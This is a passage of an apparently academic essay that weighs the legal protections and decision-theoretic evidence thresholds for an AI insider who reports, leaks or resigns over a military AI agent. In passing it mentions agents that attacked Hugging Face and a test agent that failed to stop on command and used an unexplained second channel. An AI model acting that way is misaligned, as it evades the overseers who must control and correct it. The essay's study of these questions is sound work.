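The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants. It protects an employee who discloses information and "reasonably believes" that it is evidence of, among other things, lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A federal appeals court explained how to judge this belief in a 1999 case about John White, an Air Force education official. His superiors had reassigned him after he criticized new standards for colleges teaching on military bases. The court said that his own opinion wasn't enough, even if other employees shared it. The test was whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable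 by the employee" could reasonably conclude that the government had done what he alleged. Congress added this test to the statute in 2012.

The statute's test is easier for insiders to meet than De George's evidence condition, although both involve an imaginary neutral observer. De George requires evidence that *would* convince the observer, while the statute requires only that the observer *could* reasonably reach the conclusion. The statute would therefore protect an employee even if two reasonable observers disagreed about the same facts.

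The observer also knows only what the employee knew or could easily have found out. If another team ran four thousand successful tests in a compartment that Ruth couldn't enter, those tests wouldn't count against her. But if she could have asked her manager whether a safety review existed and didn't ask, the observer would know the answer even though she didn't.

But the court also presumed that public officials do their jobs properly and in good faith, and it required "irrefragable" proof to the contrary, meaning proof that nobody could refute. Very few people, inside a secret program or outside one, could produce that. In 2012 Congress also lowered this standard, so substantial evidence is now enough to overcome the presumption.

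The appeals court also had to decide what counts as a "substantial and specific" danger. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that accidents on a parkway had increased while fewer officers patrolled it, and lost her job. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and said a danger didn't qualify if it could cause harm only in speculative or improbable conditions. It decided in 2010 that the law protected her statements about traffic safety, and she won her job back the next year. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that courts haven't read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

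Ruth works for a contractor, so the whistleblower provision from the 2013 defense act applies to her instead. It also requires a reasonable belief and covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Her three failures out of forty, with a deployment date approaching, might well be enough. The statute requires less than a belief that the program is reckless, because she wouldn't have to show that the leaders had no good reason for the risk. She can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, an official who oversees the contract, or the managers at her company who investigate misconduct, but the statute doesn't protect her if she goes to a journalist.

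The statute excludes intelligence agencies, as Delmas noted in 2015. It also excludes contractors' workers who report on an intelligence agency's activities or who learned of a problem while serving one. In 2018 Congress gave intelligence contractors' workers separate protection for reports to authorized recipients, again based on reasonable belief. Ruth is probably covered either way, but she may not know by which law, because several intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon and she doesn't know who is at the other end of the second channel.

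### Laws written for AI workers

Most private employees have less protection than contractors when the danger they report isn't illegal. For example, Sayidali and colleagues say it's unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and told a government body.

California tried to fix this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of frontier model developers who have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft set it at 100 people, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI called that version "a hard standard to meet"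 because an employee could know of a very serious danger that fell below the threshold or came about in a way the bill didn't list.

SB 53 doesn't require stronger grounds for belief than federal law does, but the belief has to concern a very large harm. Ruth's worry about a war would easily meet that threshold, but the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If using her agent for air strikes is lawful, SB 53 may not help her at all. For someone in a national AI program, this easily overlooked exclusion could matter more than the death threshold.

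Illinois has a looser rule. LawAI reports that it protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. On its face, this only requires Ruth to sincerely believe the danger exists, while a reasonable belief standard would also require her to have decent grounds.

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which six senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability or an "AI violation". In June 2026 Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower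 Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Under the U.S. Senate's text of the bill, an AI violation would include both lawbreaking and "any failure to appropriately respond to" a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers this extension beyond lawbreaking the bill's most important feature. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the words "appropriately respond" limit the protection.

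The bill's conditions limit its protection most for people who see little. Ruth can reasonably believe that the agent is dangerous, because she watched it misbehave. Nobody will tell her whether anyone has responded appropriately. A court might decide that six weeks of silence and an unchanged deployment date were enough reason to believe that nobody had. But an employer could answer that silence was normal on a classified project, and it might be right. The bill would suit people like her better if it required only a reasonable belief that the danger exists.

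Even then, it wouldn't protect a worker who gave classified documents to a reporter. The U.S. Congress's text would bar employers from punishing a worker for "any lawful act" of providing information to the listed recipients, and such a leak isn't lawful.

### European rules that allow honest mistakes

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe" that what they reported was true at the time. It covers reasonable suspicions as well as known breaches, and people who make an honest mistake keep their protection. Under certain conditions it also protects people who go to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger.

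This would do little to help Ruth's European counterpart. The directive applies only to breaches of certain EU laws, leaves national security to the member states and doesn't override their rules on classified information. It also generally excludes breaches of procurement rules that involve defense. The EU's AI Act brings reports about AI under the directive, but the act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

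The European Court of Human Rights has gone further, saying that a whistleblower must carefully verify that information is accurate "to the extent permitted by the circumstances". The court is separate from the EU and hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, including the right to free expression. It set out this requirement in 2008, when it ruled in favor of Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General. Guja had lost his job after giving a newspaper two letters which suggested that politicians were interfering in a criminal case. The court weighed the public interest in the letters against the harm from disclosing them. It also considered whether he had other channels, whether he acted in good faith, how severe the punishment was and whether the information was authentic. Verification was easy for Guja because he had the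 letters and they were genuine.

*Bucur and Toma v. Romania*, decided in 2013, is much closer to Ruth's situation. Constantin Bucur worked in the telephone surveillance department of the Romanian Intelligence Service. He noticed that the wiretap register was missing required details, such as the reason for the tap, and that many of the phones belonged to journalists, politicians and businesspeople. His superior reprimanded him for raising it. He then went to a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service, who advised him to go public, and in 1996 he played recordings at a press conference. A Romanian court gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

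Bucur hadn't seen every file, and a legitimate authorization might have existed elsewhere. The European court still found that Romania had violated his freedom of expression, and that he had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It criticized the Romanian courts for not examining whether the material deserved to be secret. The blanks were decent evidence because the service's procedure required officers to fill them in. Having seen no safety review is weaker evidence.

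*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) concerned an employee of the accounting firm PwC who was convicted and fined €1,000 for giving a journalist tax documents about multinational companies. The court ruled for him. It said that whistleblowers who have diligently tried to verify their information shouldn't lose protection merely because it later proves inaccurate. It also recognized a public interest in disclosures about lawful conduct that is controversial enough to deserve debate, though it gave them less weight than disclosures about lawbreaking. That resembles Delmas's condition, except that the court then weighs the disclosure's public benefit against the harm it causes.

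Under both the European court's test and the American observer test, how much evidence an insider needs depends on what the insider could find out. That is fair to the insider, who shouldn't lose a job because somebody hid a document. But it also means that weaker evidence can be enough when more of a program is secret, and a person with less evidence is more likely to be wrong. A belief can therefore count as reasonable without being reliable. This hardly matters for reports to an inspector general, who can investigate, but it's a bigger problem for leaks to a newspaper, because readers can't check the claims.

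### When being right is no defense

None of these protections would help Ruth much if she leaked classified information in the United States. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it. For some kinds of information, prosecutors must show that she had reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. They don't have to show that she was wrong about the program. Thoelecke (2026) explains in *The Public Interest Defense* that the act treats motive as irrelevant and doesn't allow leakers to argue that they served the public. Ruth would have no defense even if she were certain that the program was reckless and a later inquiry proved her right.

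Several scholars would change this. Thoelecke describes a defense by the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, which would apply if it was reasonable to see the exposed conduct as illegal or as systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance. The leaker would also need to have taken reasonable steps to limit the harm and chosen a channel reasonably aimed at informing the public. The government could defeat the defense only by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the leak's harm was specific, imminent and substantial, and that it outweighed the leak's expected benefits.

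Sagar and Benkler both require clear and convincing evidence, but Sagar wants it from the leaker and Benkler wants it from the government. Benkler's approach has the advantage that the government can see all its own files. They are also answering different questions, since Sagar is saying when someone should leak and Benkler is saying when a court should punish them. One could consistently think that Ruth shouldn't leak at 45% and that she shouldn't go to prison if she does.

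Congress has shown little interest in any of this. A 2022 bill that would have required prosecutors to prove intent to harm the country or help a foreign government did not advance. It wouldn't have covered Ruth anyway, because it excluded people with security clearances who had signed secrecy agreements.

Another proposal would protect insiders who reasonably believe that their disclosure lowers the probability of a catastrophe. This standard suits AI programs better than rules about lawbreaking, because it applies even if the dangerous activity is legal and disaster is unlikely. It also requires insiders to consider what their disclosure will do, which a standard based only on their beliefs about the program would not.

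Ruth currently puts the chance of a catastrophe in the first year at about 6%. Suppose a leak would get the fault fixed half the time, cutting the risk to about 3%. Suppose it would also add 2 percentage points by showing an enemy the weakness or causing a rival to rush. The total would be about 5%, so the rule would protect her. If the leak added 4 points instead, the total would be about 7% and the rule wouldn't protect her.

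The proposal would protect too many leaks, though. If a report to an inspector general would get the fault fixed 40% of the time without revealing it to any enemy, the risk would fall below 4%, and the leak would be the worse choice even though it also lowers the risk. The rule should therefore compare a leak with the best lawful alternative. The proposal also ignores harms short of catastrophe, such as an innocent engineer losing their career. And it would be hard to apply in court, because neither Ruth nor a jury could reliably estimate whether a rival would add 2 points or 4.

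### From weakest to strongest

The standards can be put in a rough order, from those that require the least evidence to those that no evidence can satisfy.

| What the insider needs | Where it comes from | What it decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An honest belief in a danger | Illinois law | Protection at work for a report |
| A reasonable belief or reasonable cause | US federal laws, SB 53, the pending federal AI bill | Protection at work for a report to specified recipients |
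| Reasonable grounds, after checking as far as possible | European Court of Human Rights | Whether a state may punish a disclosure, once the court has weighed the harm |
| A belief that is justified and true | Davis | Whether there is a duty to reveal |
| Evidence that would convince an impartial observer | De George | Whether there is a duty to go public |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Sagar | Whether a leak of state secrets is permissible |
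| No amount of evidence is enough | Espionage Act | Criminal liability for a leak |

Davis's place is debatable, because truth is in one way the hardest requirement. Delmas sets no level of evidence, so she doesn't fit anywhere. The EU directive belongs near the other rules about reasonable belief. The rows also concern different beliefs. A civil servant must reasonably believe there is a danger, while Sagar's leaker needs strong evidence of an abuse of authority, which is harder to establish even from the same documents.

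Most of the rules require more evidence when a mistaken disclosure could do more damage, which seems sensible. The Espionage Act is the exception because it sets no standard of evidence for a leaker to meet. With three bad runs and a credence of 45%, Ruth can probably go to an inspector general today with legal protection. She isn't close to the evidence Sagar would want before a leak, unless she asks about the safety review and doesn't get a yes. Even if she asked and her credence rose to 85%, she would face the same criminal charge for telling a reporter as at 45%.

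## How can the required confidence be calculated?

Most ethicists and lawmakers name a standard of evidence and leave the insider to judge whether she meets it. With decision theory, she can instead calculate the standard from the probable effects of acting. Ruth estimates how much good a leak would do if the program is reckless and how much damage it would do if the program is sound. She can then work out how likely recklessness must be for leaking to have a better expected result than saying nothing.

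### Five estimates and a formula

The calculation needs five quantities, with every gain and loss counted relative to silence:

- *p* is Ruth's credence that the program is reckless.
- *G* is the expected good the leak does if the program is reckless.
- *H* is the harm it does to others if the program is sound, for example by delaying a useful system or ruining an innocent engineer.
- *S* is the harm it does either way, for example by giving secrets to a rival.
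- *c* is the cost to Ruth herself.

If the program is reckless, the leak's result is G − S − c. If the program is sound, the result is −H − S − c. Weighting each result by its probability gives the expected result:

p × G − (1 − p) × H − S − c

Leaking is at least as good as silence when this comes to zero or more. Rearranging gives p × (G + H) ≥ H + S + c, so the threshold is:

p ≥ (H + S + c) ÷ (G + H)

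Suppose G is 100, H is 20, S is 5 and c is 10. Only the proportions matter, and here the good done by a justified leak is ten times Ruth's loss. The threshold is 35 ÷ 120, or about 29%.

Imagine 100 insiders who are each 30% sure that their program is reckless, 30 of whom are in reckless programs. If they all leak, those 30 do 3,000 units of good. The other 70 do 1,400 units of harm to sound programs, and all 100 together do another 1,500 units of harm through lost secrets and the damage to their own lives. The total is 100 units better than silence, even though 70 of the 100 leaks are false alarms. Leaking is justified under the formula despite so many false alarms because, in this example, a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

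If S and c together are larger than G, the threshold is above 100%, and Ruth shouldn't leak however sure she is.

On the strict view that people must always do whatever has the best expected result, a leak is impermissible below 29% confidence and obligatory from that point. On a looser view that lets people give extra weight to their own losses, a leak might be permissible at 29% but obligatory only at some higher figure.

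Ruth's credence of 45% is above 29%, but that threshold only compares leaking with silence, and she has other options. Suppose a report to an inspector general would do 60 units of good if the program is reckless, and almost no harm. The leak would then add only 40 units of good beyond the report, so 40 replaces 100 in the formula, and the threshold rises to 35 ÷ 60, or 58%. At 45%, she should report the fault and not leak it. Reporting can also bring retaliation, and if it harmed her half as much as leaking would, the threshold for a leak would be 50%.

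### The same calculation for juries

In 1968 John Kaplan, an American law professor, used this kind of reasoning to explain how sure a jury should be before convicting. Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* sets out the derivation. A jury can make two mistakes, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one, and it should convict when the expected harm of convicting is smaller than the expected harm of acquitting. The probability of guilt must therefore exceed the harm of a wrongful conviction divided by the sum of the harms of the two mistakes.

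The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, which is one way to understand "beyond reasonable doubt". If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which fits the "more likely than not" standard in ordinary civil cases.

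Kaplan's threshold is the leak formula with S and c set to zero. In Ruth's example it would be 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, and including S and c raises it to 29%. A juror usually suffers no comparable harm from the verdict. Ruth's threshold is so far below a jury's mainly because she treats a miss as five times as harmful as a false alarm, whereas criminal courts treat a false alarm as worse. If she thought a mistaken leak did ten times as much harm as a justified one did good, her threshold would be about 92%.

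Kaplan's formula counts only the harm from mistakes. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a fuller analysis would also include the benefits of correct decisions. Ruth's version already includes them, because G is the difference in outcome between acting and not acting against a reckless program.

Ligertwood objects that criminal courts don't work this way. He imagines a man charged with one burglary during a spate of them. If the man committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm. If he is innocent, a jury might think that convicting him does little harm, because he is unemployed, has no family to support and already has a bad reputation. Under the formula, slight evidence could then be enough to convict him. Ligertwood says the law has never allowed that, and that the criminal standard of proof stays fixed whatever the consequences. He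 thinks Kaplan's idea fits Australian civil cases better, where judges have required stronger proof of grave accusations such as fraud.

His example is a good warning for insiders too. Someone who despises her managers could lower her threshold by deciding that harm to them hardly counts. The formula can't correct this, so she should ask whether she would use the same figure for H if the people at risk were her friends.

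### When more lives are at stake

People who worry about advanced AI often argue that an insider should act on little evidence because the stakes are so high. The formula supports this if G alone is large. In the original example, multiplying only G by ten lowers the threshold from 29% to 3.4%.

If H and S are also ten times larger, the threshold is 260 ÷ 1,200, or about 22%. It falls slightly because the personal loss is small compared with the other quantities. Multiplying the three public quantities by a thousand would lower it only to about 21%, because the leak's possible harm would grow as fast as its possible good.

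Ruth's own estimates show how this could happen. Suppose an unauthorized strike would kill 10,000 people. On her earlier figures, a faulty and unguarded agent has a 10% chance of causing one in its first year, and a leak would get the fault fixed half the time. If the program is reckless for that reason, the leak saves 500 lives on average. But the leak might also add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and we can assume it does so whether or not the program is reckless. This would cost 200 lives on average. If the program is sound, say that delaying it costs another 50 lives, because tired human planners make more mistakes. Counting her personal loss as equal to one life, the threshold is:

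(50 + 200 + 1) ÷ (500 + 50) ≈ 46%

If the strike would instead kill a million people, the leak could save 50,000 lives but could also cause 20,000 deaths. The required confidence falls only to about 40%, even though the catastrophe is a hundred times worse.

Ruth may have more control over S than over anything else in the formula. With 10,000 lives at stake, her threshold would be 82% if the leak added 4 percentage points to the risk instead of 2. If she could reveal that nobody had retested the agent, but leave out how the second channel works, the leak might add only 0.1 percentage points, and her threshold would be about 11%. But officials might find a vaguer story easier to dismiss, which would reduce G.

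### If nobody listens

A leak does no good if nobody acts on it, so G should include the chance that someone will. Suppose fixing the fault would be worth 200 units. The original example's G of 100 then corresponds to a 50% chance that the leak gets the fault fixed. If the chance is 10%, G is 20 and the threshold rises to 35 ÷ 40, or 88%. At 7.5%, the threshold reaches 100%.

This slightly exaggerates the effect, because some of H also depends on people listening. A story that everyone ignores won't delay a sound program, though it could still ruin a colleague. The rival may read it even if Congress doesn't, so S could stay the same.

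Ruth has little evidence for estimating that chance. She can't use Beri and Baker's 30 cases to work out how often leaks succeed, because their sample includes only successes. She can ask narrower questions, such as whether anyone outside the program has the power to stop the deployment, and whether they could check her claim without her documents.

She also has to guess H, and a single percentage makes the answer look more exact than it is. Expert witnesses have a similar problem when they tell a court how strongly a DNA match points to a suspect, since the probability of guilt also depends on the other evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps that experts should present a table showing how the conclusion changes across a sensible range of starting assumptions. Ruth could do the same. This table keeps S at 5 and c at 10:

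| | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G = 50 | 42% | 50% | 61% |
| G = 100 | 23% | 29% | 39% |
| G = 200 | 12% | 16% | 23% |

Halving or doubling two guesses gives thresholds from 12% to 61%. Ruth's 45% exceeds seven of the nine, so the case for leaking rather than staying silent is fairly strong but not secure. Her 45% is also a guess, and if she could defend anything from 25% to 65%, the table wouldn't help her much. She would then do better to find out more than to refine the arithmetic. Someone at 5% or 90% would reach the same conclusion whichever of the nine thresholds they used.

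### Tiny chances of enormous harm

G is an expected value, so a very unlikely benefit can dominate it if the benefit is large enough. If Ruth set G at a million and kept her other figures the same, the threshold would be about 1 in 29,000. Nearly everyone in a secret AI program would then have to leak, because hardly anyone could honestly claim to be more than 99.99% sure that their program is sound.

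Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning even when the probabilities are tiny "fanaticism". *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it as the view that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some far greater disaster is worse, and for any good outcome, a tiny chance of some far greater good is better.

This is hard to avoid, although it sounds absurd. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket slightly less likely to work. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in a billion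 trillion of working, and dies that night.

There are two ways to avoid this result. One is to refuse a trade at some point, however much longer the promised life and however small the added risk. The other is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas think each answer has serious problems.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the tiny chance because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Under some of them, he says, what happened in ancient Egypt could affect which of two options is better. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some of these arguments work only against the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the remaining problems too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position. He argues that rational people may differ in how much weight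 they give to extreme risks, but that in practice they must very often rank their options by expected value, so they will sometimes have to give small probabilities a lot of weight.

Ruth doesn't need to settle this dispute, because neither her 45% nor a 10% chance of catastrophe is tiny. Someone who does rely on tiny chances also faces a more practical problem, since a leak could cause an enormous disaster as well as prevent one.

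Suppose a leak from a reckless program has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a loss of a billion units. This adds 1,000 to G in the original example and lowers the threshold to about 3%. But if a leak from a sound program has the same chance of causing such a loss, perhaps by starting a race between rivals, H also rises by 1,000 and the threshold is 49%. If the chance of causing the loss is instead one in two million, the threshold is 33%. Nobody can tell one in a million from one in two million when guessing how a foreign government will react to a news story, so the formula gives little guidance even to someone willing to act on tiny chances of enormous losses.

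### Waiting for better evidence

So far the formula has covered only two options, leaking now or never leaking. Ruth could also wait and learn more, which matters because she can still leak later but can't take back a leak.

Environmental economists have studied this problem for decades. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government that can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. The government knows what the crops will be worth but not what the forest is worth. If it preserves the forest this year, it can still clear it next year after learning more, but it can't undo the clearing. To justify clearing the forest now, the government therefore has to show that clearing is better than waiting, which is harder than showing that it is better than preserving the forest forever.

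In *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) finds that this work is formally equivalent to a theory of business investment. In both, postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something.

Ruth could learn something by asking whether a safety review exists. The earlier figures assume that 90% of sound programs and 30% of reckless ones would answer yes. A yes would therefore lower her credence that the program is reckless from 45% to about 21%, below the 29% threshold, and any other answer would raise it to about 85%.

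If silence is her only alternative, leaking today has an expected value of:

0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 20 − 15 = 19

If she asks first and leaks only when she doesn't get a yes, the expected value is about 25. She has a 31.5% chance of leaking against a reckless program and a 5.5% chance of leaking against a sound one. Waiting for the answer is worth about 6 units because it can prevent a leak that would probably do more harm than good.

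The question would be much less useful if she were already 80% sure, because a yes would lower her credence only to 57% and she would still leak. Gathering evidence that couldn't change an insider's decision only delays it.

Delay can also do permanent damage. In the OECD's example of climate policy, money spent on controls may be impossible to recover, but warming during the delay may also be irreversible. In Ruth's case, the agent might go into use before she gets an answer. If waiting would lose more than about 19% of the good a leak could do, leaking now would be better than waiting, assuming again that she has no lawful alternative. Waiting an afternoon for an answer will rarely lose that much, but waiting until a month after deployment might.

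She doesn't have to stay silent while she waits. She can send her logs to an inspector general today and ask about the review at the same time. She should also decide in advance how long she will wait, because each extra week may seem harmless on its own.

### Can duties go into a sum?

Many people will think this is the wrong way to decide. Ruth promised to keep secrets, and an innocent engineer seems to have a right not to lose a career just to improve the expected overall outcome. Boot thinks a leak always wrongs the public to some degree, even when stronger reasons justify it.

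The formula can include some of this. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* point out that Kaplan uses "utility" very broadly, without assuming utilitarianism. Ruth would break her promise whether or not the program is reckless, so the wrong of breaking it belongs in S. If she counts it as 20 units, the threshold rises from 29% to about 46%.

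The MIT notes also mention the need to consider what happens when people apply the calculation repeatedly. If every insider leaked at 29% confidence, programs would probably tighten their secrecy. Adding 10 units to S to account for this would raise the original threshold to about 38%. A rule for everyone in Ruth's position may therefore have to be stricter than a calculation about a single leak suggests.

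Someone who believes in absolute rights will reject these numbers because no benefit can outweigh an absolute right, but they still need a rule for acting under doubt. If they think Ruth may never leak, no level of confidence is enough. If they think she may leak only when she knows that the program is reckless, they have to say how much doubt is compatible with knowing. A duty to protect strangers from grave danger also has to start at some probability of danger, or she would have to act on every passing worry.

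The formula can then be used to examine a rule such as Sagar's "clear and convincing evidence", which requires roughly 75% confidence. With G at 100, S at 5 and c at 10, the formula gives 75% only if H is 240. Someone who defends his standard by its consequences must therefore think that exposing a sound program does more than twice as much harm as exposing a reckless one does good. That may be true of some leaks, such as one that reveals an undercover agent, but it's hard to believe that it's true of all leaks.

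This reply doesn't prove that the threshold should come from adding up harms and benefits. A person could choose 75% out of respect for promises and keep to it whatever the stakes, much as Ligertwood says criminal courts keep to their own standard.

Some rules depend on the kind of evidence as well as its strength. In a well-known puzzle, a bus hits a woman who can't tell which company owns it, in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. It is 80% likely that the company's bus hit her, but most people think she shouldn't win a lawsuit against the company on that figure alone. The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that the evidence should also be reasonably complete, meaning it includes what a careful investigation would be expected to find.

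By that standard, a missing safety review is poor grounds for a leak. In the case where sound programs rarely hid their reviews, a missing one made recklessness 71% likely, but that figure comes mostly from how programs in general behave. The three bad runs are better grounds because they concern this particular agent, but Ruth's evidence is incomplete until she asks where the second channel leads.

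## Does refusing to work need less evidence than leaking?

Ruth may never find out where the second channel leads, and the deployment date is getting closer. If her evidence is too incomplete to justify a leak, she could still resign or ask for other work. Most people would probably say that either step requires less evidence than leaking, but this follows from the formula only under a particular assumption about blame.

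### Why refusal looks easier to justify

Refusing to work reveals no secrets, so an enemy learns nothing about the agent's weaknesses. If Ruth leaves quietly, she accuses nobody, and no reporter goes looking for the five engineers who could have built the channel. If she is wrong, her employer has lost a tester and can hire another.

She can partly undo a refusal, but not a leak. If she later learns that a lock was there all along, she might get her job back, or a similar one, though her clearance could lapse and her old colleagues might not want her.

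Refusal also ends her own contribution. She can be sure she won't have helped with whatever the agent does next year, even if nobody listens to her.

A tester who objects to the work may not have to resign. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind staff who were trying to form a union wanted an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. With that right, she could move to a civilian project, keep her salary and come back if somebody answered her question.

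### One resignation may change little

A resignation is a weak way to stop a program. Suppose Ruth's would do 5 units of good if the program is reckless, because it causes a short delay and a manager might wonder why she left. It would do 1 unit of harm if the program is sound, reveal no secrets and cost her 3 units. The threshold formula, which sets an act's harms and costs against the good it might do, then gives:

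(1 + 0 + 3) ÷ (5 + 1) ≈ 67%

In the original example, the threshold for leaking was only 29%, so on these figures Ruth needs more than twice as much confidence to resign as to leak. Resigning is much less dangerous, but it does so little good that even a modest personal loss is hard to justify.

The sum leaves out complicity, which for Michael Davis was the whole basis of an insider's duty to speak. Suppose that not contributing to a wrong is worth another 20 units if the program is reckless. The benefit rises from 5 to 25:

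(1 + 0 + 3) ÷ (25 + 1) ≈ 15%

A leak would presumably end Ruth's contribution too, since her employer would fire her, so we should add the same 20 units for leaking. That lowers the threshold for a leak from 29% to 25%, which is above the threshold for refusal.

If she can only stay, resign or leak, she should stay if her credence is below 15%, resign if it is between 15% and about 27%, and leak if it is higher. The threshold for leaking is about 27% because leaking now has to be better than resigning as well as staying silent. It would be higher if she could also make a useful report to an inspector general. Without the 20 units, resigning is never the best of the three, because staying is better at low credences and leaking is better at high ones.

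So the claim that refusal needs less evidence depends largely on how much complicity matters. At her credence of 45%, Ruth should resign rather than stay if avoiding complicity is worth at least about 2.9 units, slightly less than she would lose by resigning.

Complicity seems to have some weight even when refusing changes nothing, though someone who cares only about results would give it none. Suppose a gang offers a taxi driver money to wait outside a bank, and another driver will take the job if he refuses. Nearly everyone thinks he should refuse, even though the robbery will happen either way. I doubt many people would change their minds if he were only 45% sure that his passengers were robbers. But we can't work out from this example whether complicity should count for 3 units or 20.

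Ruth's part is also less clear than the driver's, because her tests found the fault and may be helping to make the agent safe.

### Soldiers who doubt their war

Theologians and lawyers have long argued about whether people should take part in something grave when they know little about the reasons for it. In lectures at Salamanca in 1539, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria said that a soldier who was convinced a war was unjust must not fight, even if the king commanded it. The king's advisers had to examine the case for war because they might be able to stop it, but ordinary subjects didn't have to, and they could obey if they were merely in doubt.

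Vitoria's main argument was practical. A king can't explain his reasons to everybody, and a country whose soldiers all waited for proof would be in serious danger. He compared the soldier to a court officer who carries out a sentence despite doubts about it. Adrian of Utrecht, later pope, had argued that a man who fights in doubt exposes himself to grave sin. Vitoria replied that a soldier can doubt whether the war is just without doubting whether he may fight in it.

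If that's right, people who obey in honest doubt bear little blame, so 20 units is too high a value for avoiding complicity, and the threshold moves back toward 67%.

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He said that people in doubt should choose the lesser evil, and that disobedience is a lesser evil than killing, especially killing many innocent people. He thought even an executioner should know enough about the case to be satisfied that the prisoner deserved to die. A ruler who couldn't convince his subjects could charge them an extra tax instead of making them fight, especially if others were willing to serve.

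That last remark helps with Vitoria's worry about national defense. But if other soldiers take the doubter's place, his refusal saves none of the innocent people Grotius was worried about. It only means that he doesn't kill them himself, so Grotius's argument, too, depends on complicity mattering a good deal.

Among living philosophers, Jeff McMahan has made the best-known case against deference. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that ignorance may excuse a soldier who fights for an unjust cause but doesn't make the fighting permissible. Soldiers also have reason to distrust their confidence that their cause is just. Soldiers on both sides of a war usually believe in their cause, but the two causes can hardly both be just, and sometimes neither is. A soldier who knew nothing else about his war would have to put the chance that his side was just at 50% or less.

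David Estlund argues in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that soldiers can have a duty to obey an order to fight in an unjust war, if the order resulted from an honest mistake in a fair democratic process about whether the war was just. He compares them to a jailer who believes a prisoner is innocent but has a duty to carry out the sentence because it came from a fair trial. Estlund limits this duty in two ways. The process has to be a reasonable way of finding out whether the war is just, and some orders are so terrible that no process could make them binding.

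### Is a researcher like a soldier?

Ruth faces the same problem with evidence as the soldier. Her leaders may have good reasons that they can't tell her, and she contributes a small part of what thousands of people are building. If everyone in her position left at the first doubt, a sound program could collapse, as Vitoria argued about the army.

But nobody has ordered Ruth to keep her job. Vitoria and Estlund were asking whether a soldier may, or must, obey a command that he could go to prison for refusing. She can give notice. Their arguments could show that she may stay while in doubt, but they don't show that she has to. (A Chinese researcher in a military laboratory might be much closer to the soldier's position.)

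Grotius's argument is also weaker in Ruth's case, because his soldier kills people himself, whereas she checks whether a machine stops when an officer tells it to. McMahan's point about the two sides doesn't apply, because the American and Chinese programs could both be reckless or both be sound.

Unlike Estlund's jailer, who has no evidence that the jury lacked, Ruth has three test runs that the people who approved deployment may never have seen. A fair process deserves less deference on a question if the people deciding it didn't have the relevant evidence, so she has a reason to get the test runs to the people in charge before she decides how far to trust their judgment.

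It's also unclear which democratic decision she would be deferring to. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, so the rules came mostly from contracts that officials and companies negotiated in private. An elected president runs the Pentagon, and Congress funds it, so these contracts have some democratic authority, but much less than a war that a legislature has openly debated and voted for.

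Vitoria expected more of the king's advisers than of his soldiers, and an AI researcher falls somewhere between them. Ruth can't vote on deployment, but she understands the agent better than most of the people who can, and they might listen to her. She therefore has more of a duty to examine the matter than the king's soldiers had.

### The Google DeepMind resignations

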